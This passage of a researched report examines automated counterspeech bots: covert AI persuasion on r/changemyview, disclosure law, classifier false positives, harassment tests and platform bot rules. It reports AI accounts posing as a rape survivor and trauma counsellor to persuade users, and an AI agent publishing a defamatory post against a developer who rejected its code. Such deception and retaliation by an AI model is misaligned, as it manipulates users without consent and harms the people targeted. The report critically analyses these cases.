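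*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the models received only the post. For the second, another model also read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it. The account typically waited about 15 minutes before posting the reply.

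According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the model in the profiling prompt not to worry about ethics because the users had "provided informed consent", but the users had not consented.

The accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. Of these, 42.9% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience even though software had written them.

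The researchers reported that 18% of the personalized replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those in the community's style earned a delta, compared with about 3% of human comments. The comparison favors the bots, since the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to people or bots, and the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones. They also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or about one in 13. Profiling strangers, the most intrusive part of the method, made no clear difference to the success rate.

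The researchers also said that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments, but this is weak evidence that the disguise worked. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 of the forum did not prevent people from discussing the fake accounts, so users may ordinarily have hesitated to accuse each other. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit.

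The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it ended. The moderators informed the forum on April 26 in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), where they said that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and that they would have refused permission. They also said that the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments" and that the researchers then switched to personalized ones without consulting it again. The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to apologize and advise against publication.

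At first the university mostly stood by the project. It issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologized and permanently stopped using the data. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

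The Zurich bots argued against whatever opinion a user had posted, so the project was not counterspeech. Covert counterspeech uses the same method, however, and is harder to defend in one respect because, unlike people on r/changemyview, someone who posts an insult about refugees has not asked for counterarguments.

The most relevant concern is invented identities. A bot that claims to be a refugee could write a very effective appeal to empathy. Researchers came close to this in one of the Twitter experiments on empathy, where accounts posing as ordinary users mentioned a friend or colleague whom such tweets had hurt. That person was presumably invented too. If posters discover such a trick, they have an excuse to dismiss real refugees who object later.

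Other users may also lose trust. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether r/changemyview can still serve its purpose if people no longer trust that they are talking to each other.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The information must be clear and must reach people by their first interaction with the system. Within Article 50, the delays that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned only the separate duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form.

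The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. Charities are not exempt, so a charity in the EU that builds a bot to answer hateful posts automatically very probably has to disclose that the replies come from a bot. A line in the bot's profile may not be clear enough. If the charity uses a company's ready-made bot, this duty falls on the company.

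The position changes if staff read each draft and post it themselves, because the AI system then arguably interacts with the staff and not with the person they are replying to. Another part of Article 50 requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, which could include a correction about vaccines. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a charity that checks every reply may not have to disclose its use of AI. The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so Article 50 may not apply to a bot that a university builds only for an experiment.

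California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. A charity that answers racist posts is normally doing neither. Correcting a false claim about a candidate just before an election comes closer to the law's scope, but the charity would still have to intend to deceive people about the content to be liable. Disclosing the bot removes the liability.

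AB 410, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a much broader duty that would require bots to identify themselves when they first contact someone and to answer truthfully if asked whether they are human. An operator should check whether the bill has become law before relying on the narrower wording. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can sustain a relationship with a user. A bot that posts single replies does not do this.

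Contracts can require disclosure even where the law does not. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's usage policies require it when people are interacting with an automated system, so a charity whose bot runs on an OpenAI model may have to disclose the bot. Platforms also have their own rules on automation.

### When might concealment be justified?

The best argument for a covert bot is that it might protect people. If a disguised reply prevents an attack that a labelled one would not, the target benefits. The poster is misled only about who objected, and many people online use false names anyway.

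This argument for disguise is weak because the covert experiments found mostly small effects, and none tested whether a label would have removed them. Disguise also harms people who never agreed to it, including human counterspeakers, whom posters can now dismiss as bots. And an operator who answers posts every day for years is much more likely to be found out than a researcher who sends each person one reply over a few weeks.

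Mun and colleagues conclude that any system that generates automated counterspeech should clearly disclose that it is not human. They are less sure how much people should disclose about replies they write with AI help. A reasonable rule is to require disclosure unless a person has read the reply, agrees with it and posts it under their own account, because in that case readers are right to think that someone objected.

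Researchers have a better case for temporary concealment. Telling people about an experiment beforehand can change the behaviour being studied, and asking for consent would leave out most of the people who post hate. But these reasons justify hiding only what the experiment requires. Munger needed to vary the apparent race of the sender because the experiment was about race. The Zurich team could have tested the quality of a model's arguments without posting comments written as if by a rape survivor.

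Researchers who can't ask each individual for permission can ask the community instead. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and pointed to a list of studies the forum had taken part in. They say they would have refused in this case, but expecting a refusal does not justify failing to ask.

How researchers debrief people should depend on what they did to them. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes a study in which automated accounts, one presented as human and one as a bot, gave awards to Reddit users. The researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post that lists the accounts, because recipients were unlikely to remember an award. A public rebuke is more memorable and less welcome, so its recipient deserves a direct message. Researchers could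 send it from a university address, which would largely resolve Munger's worry about giving personal details to harassers.

Researchers could measure how much less effective replies are when they come from a labelled bot instead of a person, without deceiving anyone about the sender. They would write a set of replies, recruit volunteers who agree with the replies, and randomly decide whether a volunteer posts each one from their own account or a clearly labelled bot does. They would then compare the outcomes.

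## What happens when a bot answers the wrong post or gets its facts wrong?

When a bot answers a harmless post, it publicly accuses someone who has done nothing wrong, and other readers may join in. Suppose the student union's bot rebukes the user who was "tired of people calling foreign students freeloaders". Deleting that comment by mistake would have silenced the user, but few others would have known about it. A reply leaves the comment up and the user can object, but it also puts an accusation directly below their name, where friends, colleagues and strangers can read it.

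In the Polish experiment, tweets that the bot answered drew more replies from other users. Reviewers had already removed the harmless tweets they spotted, so nobody knows whether a mistaken rebuke has the same effect. If it does, a bot's mistakes would start small pile-ons against innocent people. Obermaier and colleagues warn that repeated misclassification could make counterspeech in general seem unfair and reduce people's trust in it.

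### Why rare hate leads to many false accusations

Most posts are harmless, so a low error rate can still produce many false positives. If 1% of a million posts are hateful, a classifier with 80% recall catches 8,000 of the 10,000 hateful posts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 990,000, that adds 9,900 harmless posts. Its precision is then 8,000 out of 17,900, or 45%, so more than half of the bot's rebukes would go to harmless posts.

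The general formula is

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of posts that are hateful and the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. The table applies the same classifier to a million posts at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
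|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 0.29% | 2,320 | 9,971 | 19% |

The lowest figure is the most realistic for a bot that scans a whole platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. The estimate is based on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, labeled by trained native speakers. To reach 90% precision at that prevalence with the same recall, a classifier could wrongly flag at most about one in every 3,900 harmless tweets.

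Searching for keywords first raises the prevalence among the posts the classifier sees, and so its precision, at the cost of missing other hate.

### From the test set to the live platform

In testing, the classifier that Podolak and colleagues used had a precision of 1.00. On live tweets, reviewers found that 238 of the 1,282 drafts answered a tweet that wasn't hateful, for a precision of about 81%.

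The base rate explains much of this drop. If the same proportion of all 3,143 flagged tweets was harmless, the classifier wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the harmless tweets it processed, as in the example above. But a third of the 632 tweets in the researchers' dataset were hateful, a far higher share than on the live platform. At a 1% error rate, the classifier would wrongly flag only about four of the dataset's 421 harmless tweets, and fewer in whatever part the researchers held back for testing. It could therefore get a perfect test score and still make hundreds of mistakes on the live platform.

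The reviewers rejected another 168 drafts because of the reply itself.

| Reason for rejection | Drafts | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet not hateful | 238 | Some were complaints about a dispute over Ukrainian grain, which was missing from the training data |
| Low-quality reply | 91 | On topic, but close to spam |
| Off-topic reply | 43 | Often the tweet had a video, image or link that the model couldn't interpret |
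| False or unverified claim | 16 | The model tried to debunk true statements that were slightly critical of Ukrainians |
| Unsuitable source | 15 | The article cited did not contain the relevant information |
| Controversial reply | 3 | One described Ukrainians as "our workforce" |

The Reddit detector that Bilewicz and colleagues used had a precision of over 93%, which shows that a bot can do better. It combined 43 submodels to handle features such as indirect speech. In r/MensRights, the company counted personal attacks in less than 1% of comments. If attacks were as rare in both communities the detector monitored, it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless comment in 1,000, though perhaps only by ignoring doubtful cases.

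Munger relied on context and personal judgment to select users. He considered only those who had put an offensive term in at least 3% of their tweets, then excluded by hand those who were joking with friends, a step he calls "inherently subjective". That step made his planned study of misogynist slurs unworkable.

Widely available tools do much worse on a representative sample of tweets. Tonneau and colleagues found that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. For the best conventional classifier in each language, precision averaged over different thresholds ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French, and was 11% in English. These figures are rough because each language had at most about 180 hateful tweets. The language model GPT-5.1, when given a definition of hate speech, found most of the hateful tweets but with very low precision. Newer models may do better, but the human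 annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful.

### Who gets wrongly accused?

The most common false positives were tweets that used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were of this kind. Most of the other mistakes involved tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, or that depended on context or unusual spelling.

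Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as counterspeech that quotes an insult, and on hateful sentences without slurs or explicit insults. Three were guard models, which are language models built to screen requests to chatbots. The table gives the English results.

| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Implicit hate missed |
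|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Small Qwen3Guard | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Larger Qwen3Guard | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

These sentences were meant to be hard, so the systems would flag a much smaller share of ordinary posts. The guard models were also not designed for this task, and two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems. Still, the results show that a language model can be very good at finding hate and still very often flag harmless speech.

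A bot can mistake a post that quotes harmful content in order to rebut it for the harmful content itself. The small Qwen3Guard model flagged counterspeech about 65% of the time, so a bot that relied on it would often rebuke people who were posting counterspeech themselves. The Polish bot had a similar problem with tweets that described a provocative statement from a video or interview before debunking it.

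Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur against that group, using it to express affection or pride. The same model flagged 52% of these uses in the English test. Knowing more about who wrote a post might help, but when Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, gave a model an estimate of whether the writer was LGBTQ+, it did no better than a strong standard model in Italian and Spanish. A bot that guessed strangers' sexual orientation would also invade their privacy.

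Even members of the same community often disagree about posts that use a slur it has reclaimed. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. For two of the slurs, scores from Google's toxicity tool matched participants' judgments more closely when participants imagined that the author was an outsider. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, but the results suggest that there is often no single correct answer for a bot to learn.

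In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used open classifier scored African-American English on average 1.8 times higher for toxicity than standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". Differences in subject matter could explain part of this gap. But in earlier research that Sabadin and colleagues review, people were less likely to label a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect, so some of the bias comes from the labels used to train classifiers.

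Sarcasm can lead a bot to answer a harmless post or miss a hateful one. If someone answers the freeloader post with "Sure, and foreign students made it rain yesterday too", a bot that ignores the thread may mistake the reply for another complaint about foreign students. Sarcastic hate can escape detection because it often contains no obvious insult. Friendly mockery can also be mistaken for hate. In another study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, a toxicity tool rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

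A Polish farmer may object to imports of Ukrainian grain without hating Ukrainians. Podolak and colleagues recognize that people can have legitimate political or practical reasons for calling to suspend aid, and that the line between such criticism and hate is subjective. A bot replying to the farmer could wrongly treat the farmer as hateful and also deny something true. It would then look like a political campaigner, which would give people with the same concerns a reason to ignore it when it was right.

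Many of these mistakes affect the people a bot is supposed to defend. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services wrongly flagged counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, partly because they treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. Members of these groups have particular reason to write about them.

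Error rates also vary by language. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, the highest of the 11 languages, and missed 15.9% of the implicit hate, compared with 0.7% in English. Arabic speakers would therefore get more false accusations and less protection. Some apparent errors are debatable, though, because native speakers had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences in the French test as hateful.

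### Mistakes in the reply

A bot can choose the right post and still answer it badly. The Polish reviewers rejected 16% of the drafts that answered genuinely hateful tweets (168 drafts) because of the reply itself.

In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, 23 experts reviewed 324 replies that GPT-4o-mini had written using material from charities and fact-checkers. About 40% needed no changes. One draft answered a claim about Barack Obama's views on immigration without saying when he had expressed them. The draft wasn't false, but readers could have taken an old remark for a recent one. A fact-checker added the date, 2005, and noted that Obama was a senator then. The fact-checker also removed a sentence about immigrants' contributions that didn't fit the fact-checkers' guidelines.

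Invented facts do more damage in counterspeech than in most other writing, because the bot is publicly telling someone that they are wrong. If the bot makes a mistake, the poster can use it to discredit the whole reply, including the true parts.

A reply can also repeat the prejudice it is meant to rebut. The phrase "Ukrainians are our workforce" was meant as praise, but it implies that refugees are welcome because they are useful. Damo and colleagues, whose prompts state the stereotype behind a post, warn that language models can produce harmful or inaccurate replies and should not be used for counterspeech without human oversight.

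Condescension is harder to filter because no single word causes it. One of the Reddit bot's messages read, "Actually, I kind of get how you feel. but please don't offend anybody." A user who had just insulted a stranger might find this patronizing, and one the bot had answered by mistake would have good reason to. A long reply can also sound like a lecture. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), replies by charity staff averaged about 25 words, while three language models without special instructions averaged 44 to 74 words on a different set of posts.

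A sharper tone makes it more dangerous for a bot to target the wrong person. Participants in *Echoes of Norms* thought a sharper tone attracted more attention, and one said it could draw onlookers into the same emotion and persuade them to side with the bot. This is a reason to avoid a sharper tone when the bot might have the wrong person.

### What the safeguards cost

**Human approval** catches mistakes in both the choice of post and the reply, but people have to read many harmless posts to find the hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets that classifiers scored highest for hate contained about half of all hateful tweets. In a million tweets, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones. At the researchers' assumed rate of 100 tweets an hour, that takes 320 hours, or 960 if three people check each tweet. Checking the replies would take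 more time.

Finding more of the hate takes disproportionately more reviewing. In *NaijaHate* (2024), reviewing about 9,200 Nigerian tweets a day found 60% of the hate, but finding 76% meant reviewing ten times as many. If each reviewer checked 100 tweets an hour, the team would grow from about 12 full-time reviewers to 115. *HateDay* (2024) reports that in most of the languages and countries studied, reviewing 1% of all tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of hate.

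The choice of reviewers also matters. The four in the Polish experiment were all Polish men aged 20 to 25. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. A charity could recruit reviewers from the communities involved, although the disagreement over reclaimed slurs shows that one person can't speak for a whole group.

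Using a language model as the reviewer would be cheaper. But *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that such models' agreement with people varies widely with the model, the dataset and the quality being judged. In its own experiments, some set-ups agreed with experts much more when the researchers used the scores only to choose the better of two replies. Such comparisons are less useful for approval, because the better reply may still be unfit to post.

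With a higher threshold, a bot answers fewer posts and makes fewer false accusations. Suppose the higher threshold halves recall to 40% and cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. In a million posts of which 1% are hateful, the bot would answer 4,000 hateful posts and 990 harmless ones, a precision of 80%. At 0.29% prevalence, it would answer 1,160 hateful posts and 997 harmless ones, so almost half of its replies would still be mistakes.

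Real classifiers may improve less than this, because rude but harmless posts often get very high scores. Ghimire also points out that a seemingly neutral threshold can turn a biased score into discrimination. If a classifier gives higher scores to posts in one dialect, a bot using the same threshold for everyone will rebuke people who write in that dialect more often.

**An appeal route** lets recipients tell the operator that the bot was wrong. In the original example, if one in ten of the 17,900 recipients appealed and each appeal took five minutes to review, the operator would need about 150 hours. Appeals would also need quick decisions, because tweets get most of their views within hours and a decision the next day would come too late for most readers. The operator should also post a visible correction, since quietly deleting the rebuke would leave people who had already read it with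 a false impression.

Operators can limit the harm more easily by choosing replies that do less damage when they go to the wrong person. If a bot replies to a comment defending foreign students, a sentence about ticket inspections is merely redundant, while "Please stop spreading hate" falsely accuses the commenter. But operators would have to give up warnings and most appeals to norms, because these assume that the poster has done something wrong.

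## When does automated counterspeech become harassment?

Automated counterspeech becomes harassment when the recipient can't get away from it, or when its main purpose is to hurt or provoke them. One civil reply is rarely harassment, even if it goes to the wrong person. Five tests help tell the difference.

- Number: how many replies does one person get?
- Persistence: do the replies continue after the person has asked the bot to stop or blocked it?
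- Tone: does the wording answer the post, or does it mainly mock or provoke the author?
- Following: does the bot react to particular posts, or does it track a person from thread to thread?
- Coordination: do several accounts answer the same person on one operator's instructions?

Persistence is the most important test of whether automated counterspeech has become harassment, and the other tests are matters of degree. Someone who has told a bot to stop has already received its message, so further replies mostly add pressure.

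The list leaves out whether the recipient deserves criticism. People who harass strangers online usually think the strangers deserve it, so that test would excuse most harassment. The drawback is that the list doesn't distinguish a bot that pesters a neo-Nazi from one that pesters a nurse.

### Keeping a harasser busy

Tech Times UK's *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments* (2026) describes how Marcus Hutchins, a British security expert who helped stop the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017, built a tool that keeps abusive commenters arguing with a machine. When someone left a mean comment under one of his posts, Hutchins read the account's history. If it looked like a serial harasser's, he put it on a watchlist. The tool intercepted that person's later replies and passed them to a language model, which wrote the answers. In the prompt, Hutchins told the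 model that it was a calm, confident human being and that "your job is to be as annoying as possible while still keeping them engaged".

Hutchins says his aim is to protect other people. He argues that blocking harassers, which is the usual advice, leads them to look for someone whom the abuse will hurt more. That aim arguably makes the tool counterspeech under the intention definition, but the tool doesn't try to persuade. Hutchins wanted answers that would "guarantee a reply", so a concession that ended the argument would be a failure for his tool, though it would be a success for a bot designed to persuade.

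Hutchins tested the tool for three days. One person spent about 20 minutes a day arguing with it, and the account went private after Hutchins revealed the trick. Another argued with the bot in the thread where Hutchins was explaining it. This shows that the tool can hold someone's attention, but not that anyone else received less abuse. The 20 minutes may have replaced time spent attacking other people or added to it, and an argument designed to annoy could leave the harasser angrier with the next target.

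An earlier bot used the same tactic on email fraudsters. According to Trend Micro's *AI Bot Re:scam Turns the Tables on Scammers*, people forwarded suspicious emails to Netsafe, a New Zealand online safety organization, which checked that each was a scam before its bot replied to the sender. Such exchanges waste fraudsters' working time, but they may be no loss to people who enjoy arguing.

Hutchins's tool fails the test of tone by design. It does better on the test of following, because it answers people who have come to him, and they can end the exchange by not replying. Arguetron, a Twitter bot that Sarah Nyberg launched in 2016, had the same advantage because it argued with anyone who replied to it but never started an argument. The Next Web (2016) reports that some of its arguments lasted for hours and that it also argued with people who agreed with it. Engadget's *Sarah Nyberg's Twitter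 bot feeds the emptiness of alt-right trolls* (2016) describes a contrasting case, Nigel Leck's 2010 bot @AI_AGW, which searched for people who denied global warming and sent them explanations of the science. Leck's bot sent more useful replies, but the people Arguetron argued with had more clearly consented to the exchange.

### Impostor Buster

In December 2016, the journalist Yair Rosenberg and the developer Neal Chandra launched Impostor Buster, a Twitter bot that exposed racists posing as members of minorities. Rosenberg explained in Tablet that the impostors would take a photograph of, say, a Hasidic Jew, add a suitable biography, and post bigoted remarks in conversations that tens of thousands of people might read. Readers would think the bigot was Jewish.

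The bot had a list of such accounts. Whenever one of them tweeted, the bot replied with prepared evidence and a warning such as "this account is a racist impersonating a Jew to defame Jews". Readers could suggest names for the list, which Rosenberg says he and Chandra curated carefully to avoid false positives. One impostor changed usernames several times to escape the bot, then made the account private.

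The people the bot exposed reported it to Twitter in large numbers. Twitter suspended it in April 2017, restored it after the Anti-Defamation League intervened, and banned it permanently that December. In a *New York Times* response quoted by Raw Story, Rosenberg accepted that many people had blocked and complained about the bot, but pointed out that they were neo-Nazis. In his view, the bot had been "doing Twitter's job for it".

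Twitter told Rosenberg that people had blocked the account because of "high volumes of untargeted, unsolicited, or duplicative content". In a public statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Jewish journalist says Twitter sided with neo-Nazis* (2017), the company called counterspeech "a healthy use of Twitter" but said that everyone had to follow its rules, including those against spammy behavior and automated mentions.

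The Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), an Australian charity, took a position between the two. OHPI's *Tackling Hate on Twitter* explains that the bot had to send many similar messages, and that the impostors blocked it to keep the warnings out of their feeds. The blocks and reports then triggered Twitter's automatic safeguards. OHPI wanted Twitter to restore the bot and exempt it from those safeguards. But it rejected Rosenberg's wider argument that exposing bigots is better than banning them, and noted that Facebook usually removed similar impostor accounts within two or three days.

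Twitter's rule was reasonable, and Rosenberg himself called its justifications "both entirely accurate and utterly absurd". A platform can't easily write a rule that lets bots pester only people who deserve it. The enforcement was much worse, because Twitter seems to have counted complaints without considering who made them. It also left many of the impostors' accounts in place. Removing them would have protected readers better and made the bot unnecessary.

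The table applies the tests to these bots and to Munger's slur experiment.

| Bot | Replies to one person | How the person can stop it | Tone | Follows the person? | Several accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munger's accounts | One | Nothing to stop | Mild reproach | No | No, one account per person |
| Impostor Buster | One for every tweet | One person managed it by going private | Blunt accusation | Yes | No |
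| Hutchins's tool | As many as the person answers | Stop replying | Deliberately annoying | No | No |
| Arguetron | As many as the person answers | Stop replying | Combative | No | No |

Impostor Buster does badly on number, persistence and following, but the justification for its replies is the strongest. They were meant to warn the people being deceived, and an impostor who could turn them off would have gone on deceiving others. This justification depends entirely on the bot's list of impostors being accurate. If the list had included a real Hasidic Jew with unpleasant opinions, the bot would have called that person a fake under every tweet they posted.

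### Forty bots, one reply each

Automated counterspeech can become harassment even when no single operator is harassing anyone. For example, forty groups might each run a counterspeech bot without knowing about the others, with each bot sending at most one polite reply to a post. If a teenager makes a crude joke about refugees and half of the bots flag it, the teenager gets twenty polite rebukes within minutes.

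How often this happens to people who have done nothing wrong depends on whether the bots make the same mistakes. If each of the forty bots wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, together they will send 40,000 mistaken replies per 100,000 harmless posts. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 27,000 posts will get exactly one such reply, and only about five will get five or more. But if all forty use the same classifier, 1,000 posts will get forty replies each. The second case is probably more realistic, since small charities would tend to choose from the same few free or cheap models.

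Polite replies can still cause this problem. In December 2024, bots flooded Bluesky, a social network similar to X, with replies saying they "respectfully disagree" with posts. Willison describes this in *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky* as an attempt to goad people into continuing an argument, though it was unclear what the operators stood to gain. Unlike the forty charities, these bots seem to have had a common source, but the effect on the person receiving the replies is much the same.

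The charities could largely solve their problem if their bots waited a random time and checked for other bots' replies before posting. If the twenty bots that flagged the joke spread their replies over an hour, the replies would be about three minutes apart on average. The first reply would usually be visible before the second bot checked, so the other bots would not need to post. This works only if bots carry a label that other software can read.

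### Who decides what is hateful or false?

An operator can redirect a counterspeech bot at critics by changing its definition of harm, search terms and approved sources. A government could define any post that disputes its inflation figures as misinformation and answer each one with a polite correction and a link to the statistics office. A movement could do the same by classifying criticism of its leader as hate. Each reply might be civil and even accurate, but dozens of them under every article might make a journalist look discredited to readers or discourage the journalist from writing about inflation.

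The tests for following and coordination would catch such a campaign, but only if outsiders could tell that one operator ran the accounts. Rieger and Haim warn of "AI swarms", networks of coordinated AI personas that can fill the internet with fabricated content. They also describe the Doppelgänger campaign, which from 2022 used dozens of websites imitating respected news outlets to spread disinformation around Western elections. Researchers linked it to Russia's Social Design Agency. The campaign shows that political operators will pay for this kind of automation, although it did not involve answering critics. Obermaier and colleagues expect that AI could also be used to target counterspeakers more systematically.

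People who don't control a bot may still be able to direct it at someone. If a bot answers any post that twenty users have reported, twenty people in a private chat can make it reply to a victim they choose. Operators can prevent this by treating a report only as a reason to look at a post, never as evidence that the post is hateful. According to OHPI, trolls similarly used Facebook's reporting system to get groups that opposed antisemitism temporarily shut down, and Facebook then took steps to stop this.

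An AI agent, a program that can take a series of online actions on its own, may also attack someone without a campaign behind it. In a case reported in 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, an American software engineer, apparently after he rejected its contribution to a project he manages. AI Threat Watch's *Attacked by a Bot* says the post mixed real information about him with false claims and accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. Shambaugh quickly recognized that the post was machine-written but worried that other people might not realize this about a similar post.

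The post was not a reply to hateful or false speech, but a badly designed counterspeech bot might also accuse someone of prejudice and support the accusation with material about that person. A test based only on the number of posts would not count it as harassment, because there was only one. Its tone and the search through Shambaugh's background make it look like harassment. On November 14, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, asked whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and predicted that both deliberate and unintended cases would become more common.

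### Could a counterspeech bot run on the main platforms?

X rules out most counterspeech bots. PiunikaWeb notes that the technical restriction from February 2026 exempts enterprise customers and "public utility" apps, but those operators must still follow X's *Automation rules*, which forbid automated replies based on keyword searches alone. The recipient must have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and the bot may send only one reply per interaction. Under these rules, X could approve a bot that answers people who summon it, but not one that looks for hateful posts and replies to strangers.

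X's *Restricted Use Cases* prohibits developers from inferring or storing information about a user's political beliefs or alleged crimes. An operator that keeps a list of racist accounts could easily break this rule, especially in countries such as Germany, where some hate speech is a crime.

Bluesky is about as strict. Its *Bots* page tells developers that a bot should interact only with users who have tagged it, and its developer guidelines treat as spam automated or bulk replies that notify a user. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* also prohibit automated harassment systems and allow the company to restrict accounts that often post replies "made primarily to anger, provoke, or belittle". A bot with Hutchins's prompt would be an obvious candidate for restriction.

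However, Bluesky also lets people run labeling services that other users can subscribe to. A modern Impostor Buster could label fake accounts for its subscribers without replying to anyone. Subscribers would have asked for the warnings, and the impostor couldn't turn them off. But people who had never heard of the service would still be deceived.

Reddit is more open to bots. In March 2026 it announced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Chief executive Steve Huffman titled his post "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that developers can register compliant accounts for the label and that Reddit will keep removing accounts that break its rules. Since moderators largely control their own communities, a labeled counterspeech bot would probably have its best chance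 where moderators had invited it.

On Facebook and Instagram, Meta's tools for outside developers have mainly let a business answer people who comment on its posts, mention it or message it, so an operator has no ordinary way to send automatic replies to strangers.

A platform can shut down a bot that breaks its rules even if the bot breaks no law. Harassment law usually requires repeated conduct. In England and Wales, for example, harassment of one person requires at least two incidents, so a single reply from one operator would not normally qualify. Impostor Buster's dozens of replies to the same account would be harder to defend, though a court would also consider whether they were reasonable. In the EU, the operator may separately have to disclose that the replies come from a bot.

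### Bots on both sides

If one side uses bots, the other side can too. A counterspeech bot might correct a false claim, and an opposing bot might flag the correction as propaganda and answer it. If each bot takes three minutes to reply, they will add 20 replies an hour to the thread, or 480 a day. Readers would see a fierce dispute, though perhaps no humans were involved. Bots already talk to each other on Bluesky. The blog astral100 describes a network of unlabeled accounts, documented in May 2026, whose invented characters chatted about hiking, nursing shifts and raising children.

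A limit of one reply per interaction doesn't stop such a loop if each new reply counts as another interaction. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation*, the rules of a server on the social network Mastodon, allows a bot to answer when someone tags it, but not to keep responding just because later replies in the thread tag it automatically. A simpler limit would be two replies per bot in any thread, which would end an argument between two bots after four replies.

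Operators also need to limit how many replies each person receives across all threads. Even if each bot sent a person only one reply a week, forty bots could send that person 2,080 replies a year. Only the platform can reliably cap the total, because only it can see every bot. It could, for instance, allow no more than two automated replies under a post.

Recipients should be able to opt out without finding a form. X's *Developer Guidelines* tell developers to detect common phrases such as "stop" and obey them immediately. Blocking the bot should also count as an opt-out, and an opt-out from one account should cover all of the operator's other accounts. People who post hate will opt out too, and the bot will then be unable to reach bystanders under their later posts. That is a real loss, but an operator who ignores opt-outs from people it considers hateful will also ignore those from people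 it has misjudged.

The same guidelines require a bot's profile to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator and link to an account that a person manages. With only a label, recipients know they are dealing with software but not whom to ask for a correction. Labels also depend on enforcement. astral100 reports that after Bluesky introduced a voluntary automation label in March 2026, one bot whose operator ignored a request to use it was still posting about 142 replies a day.
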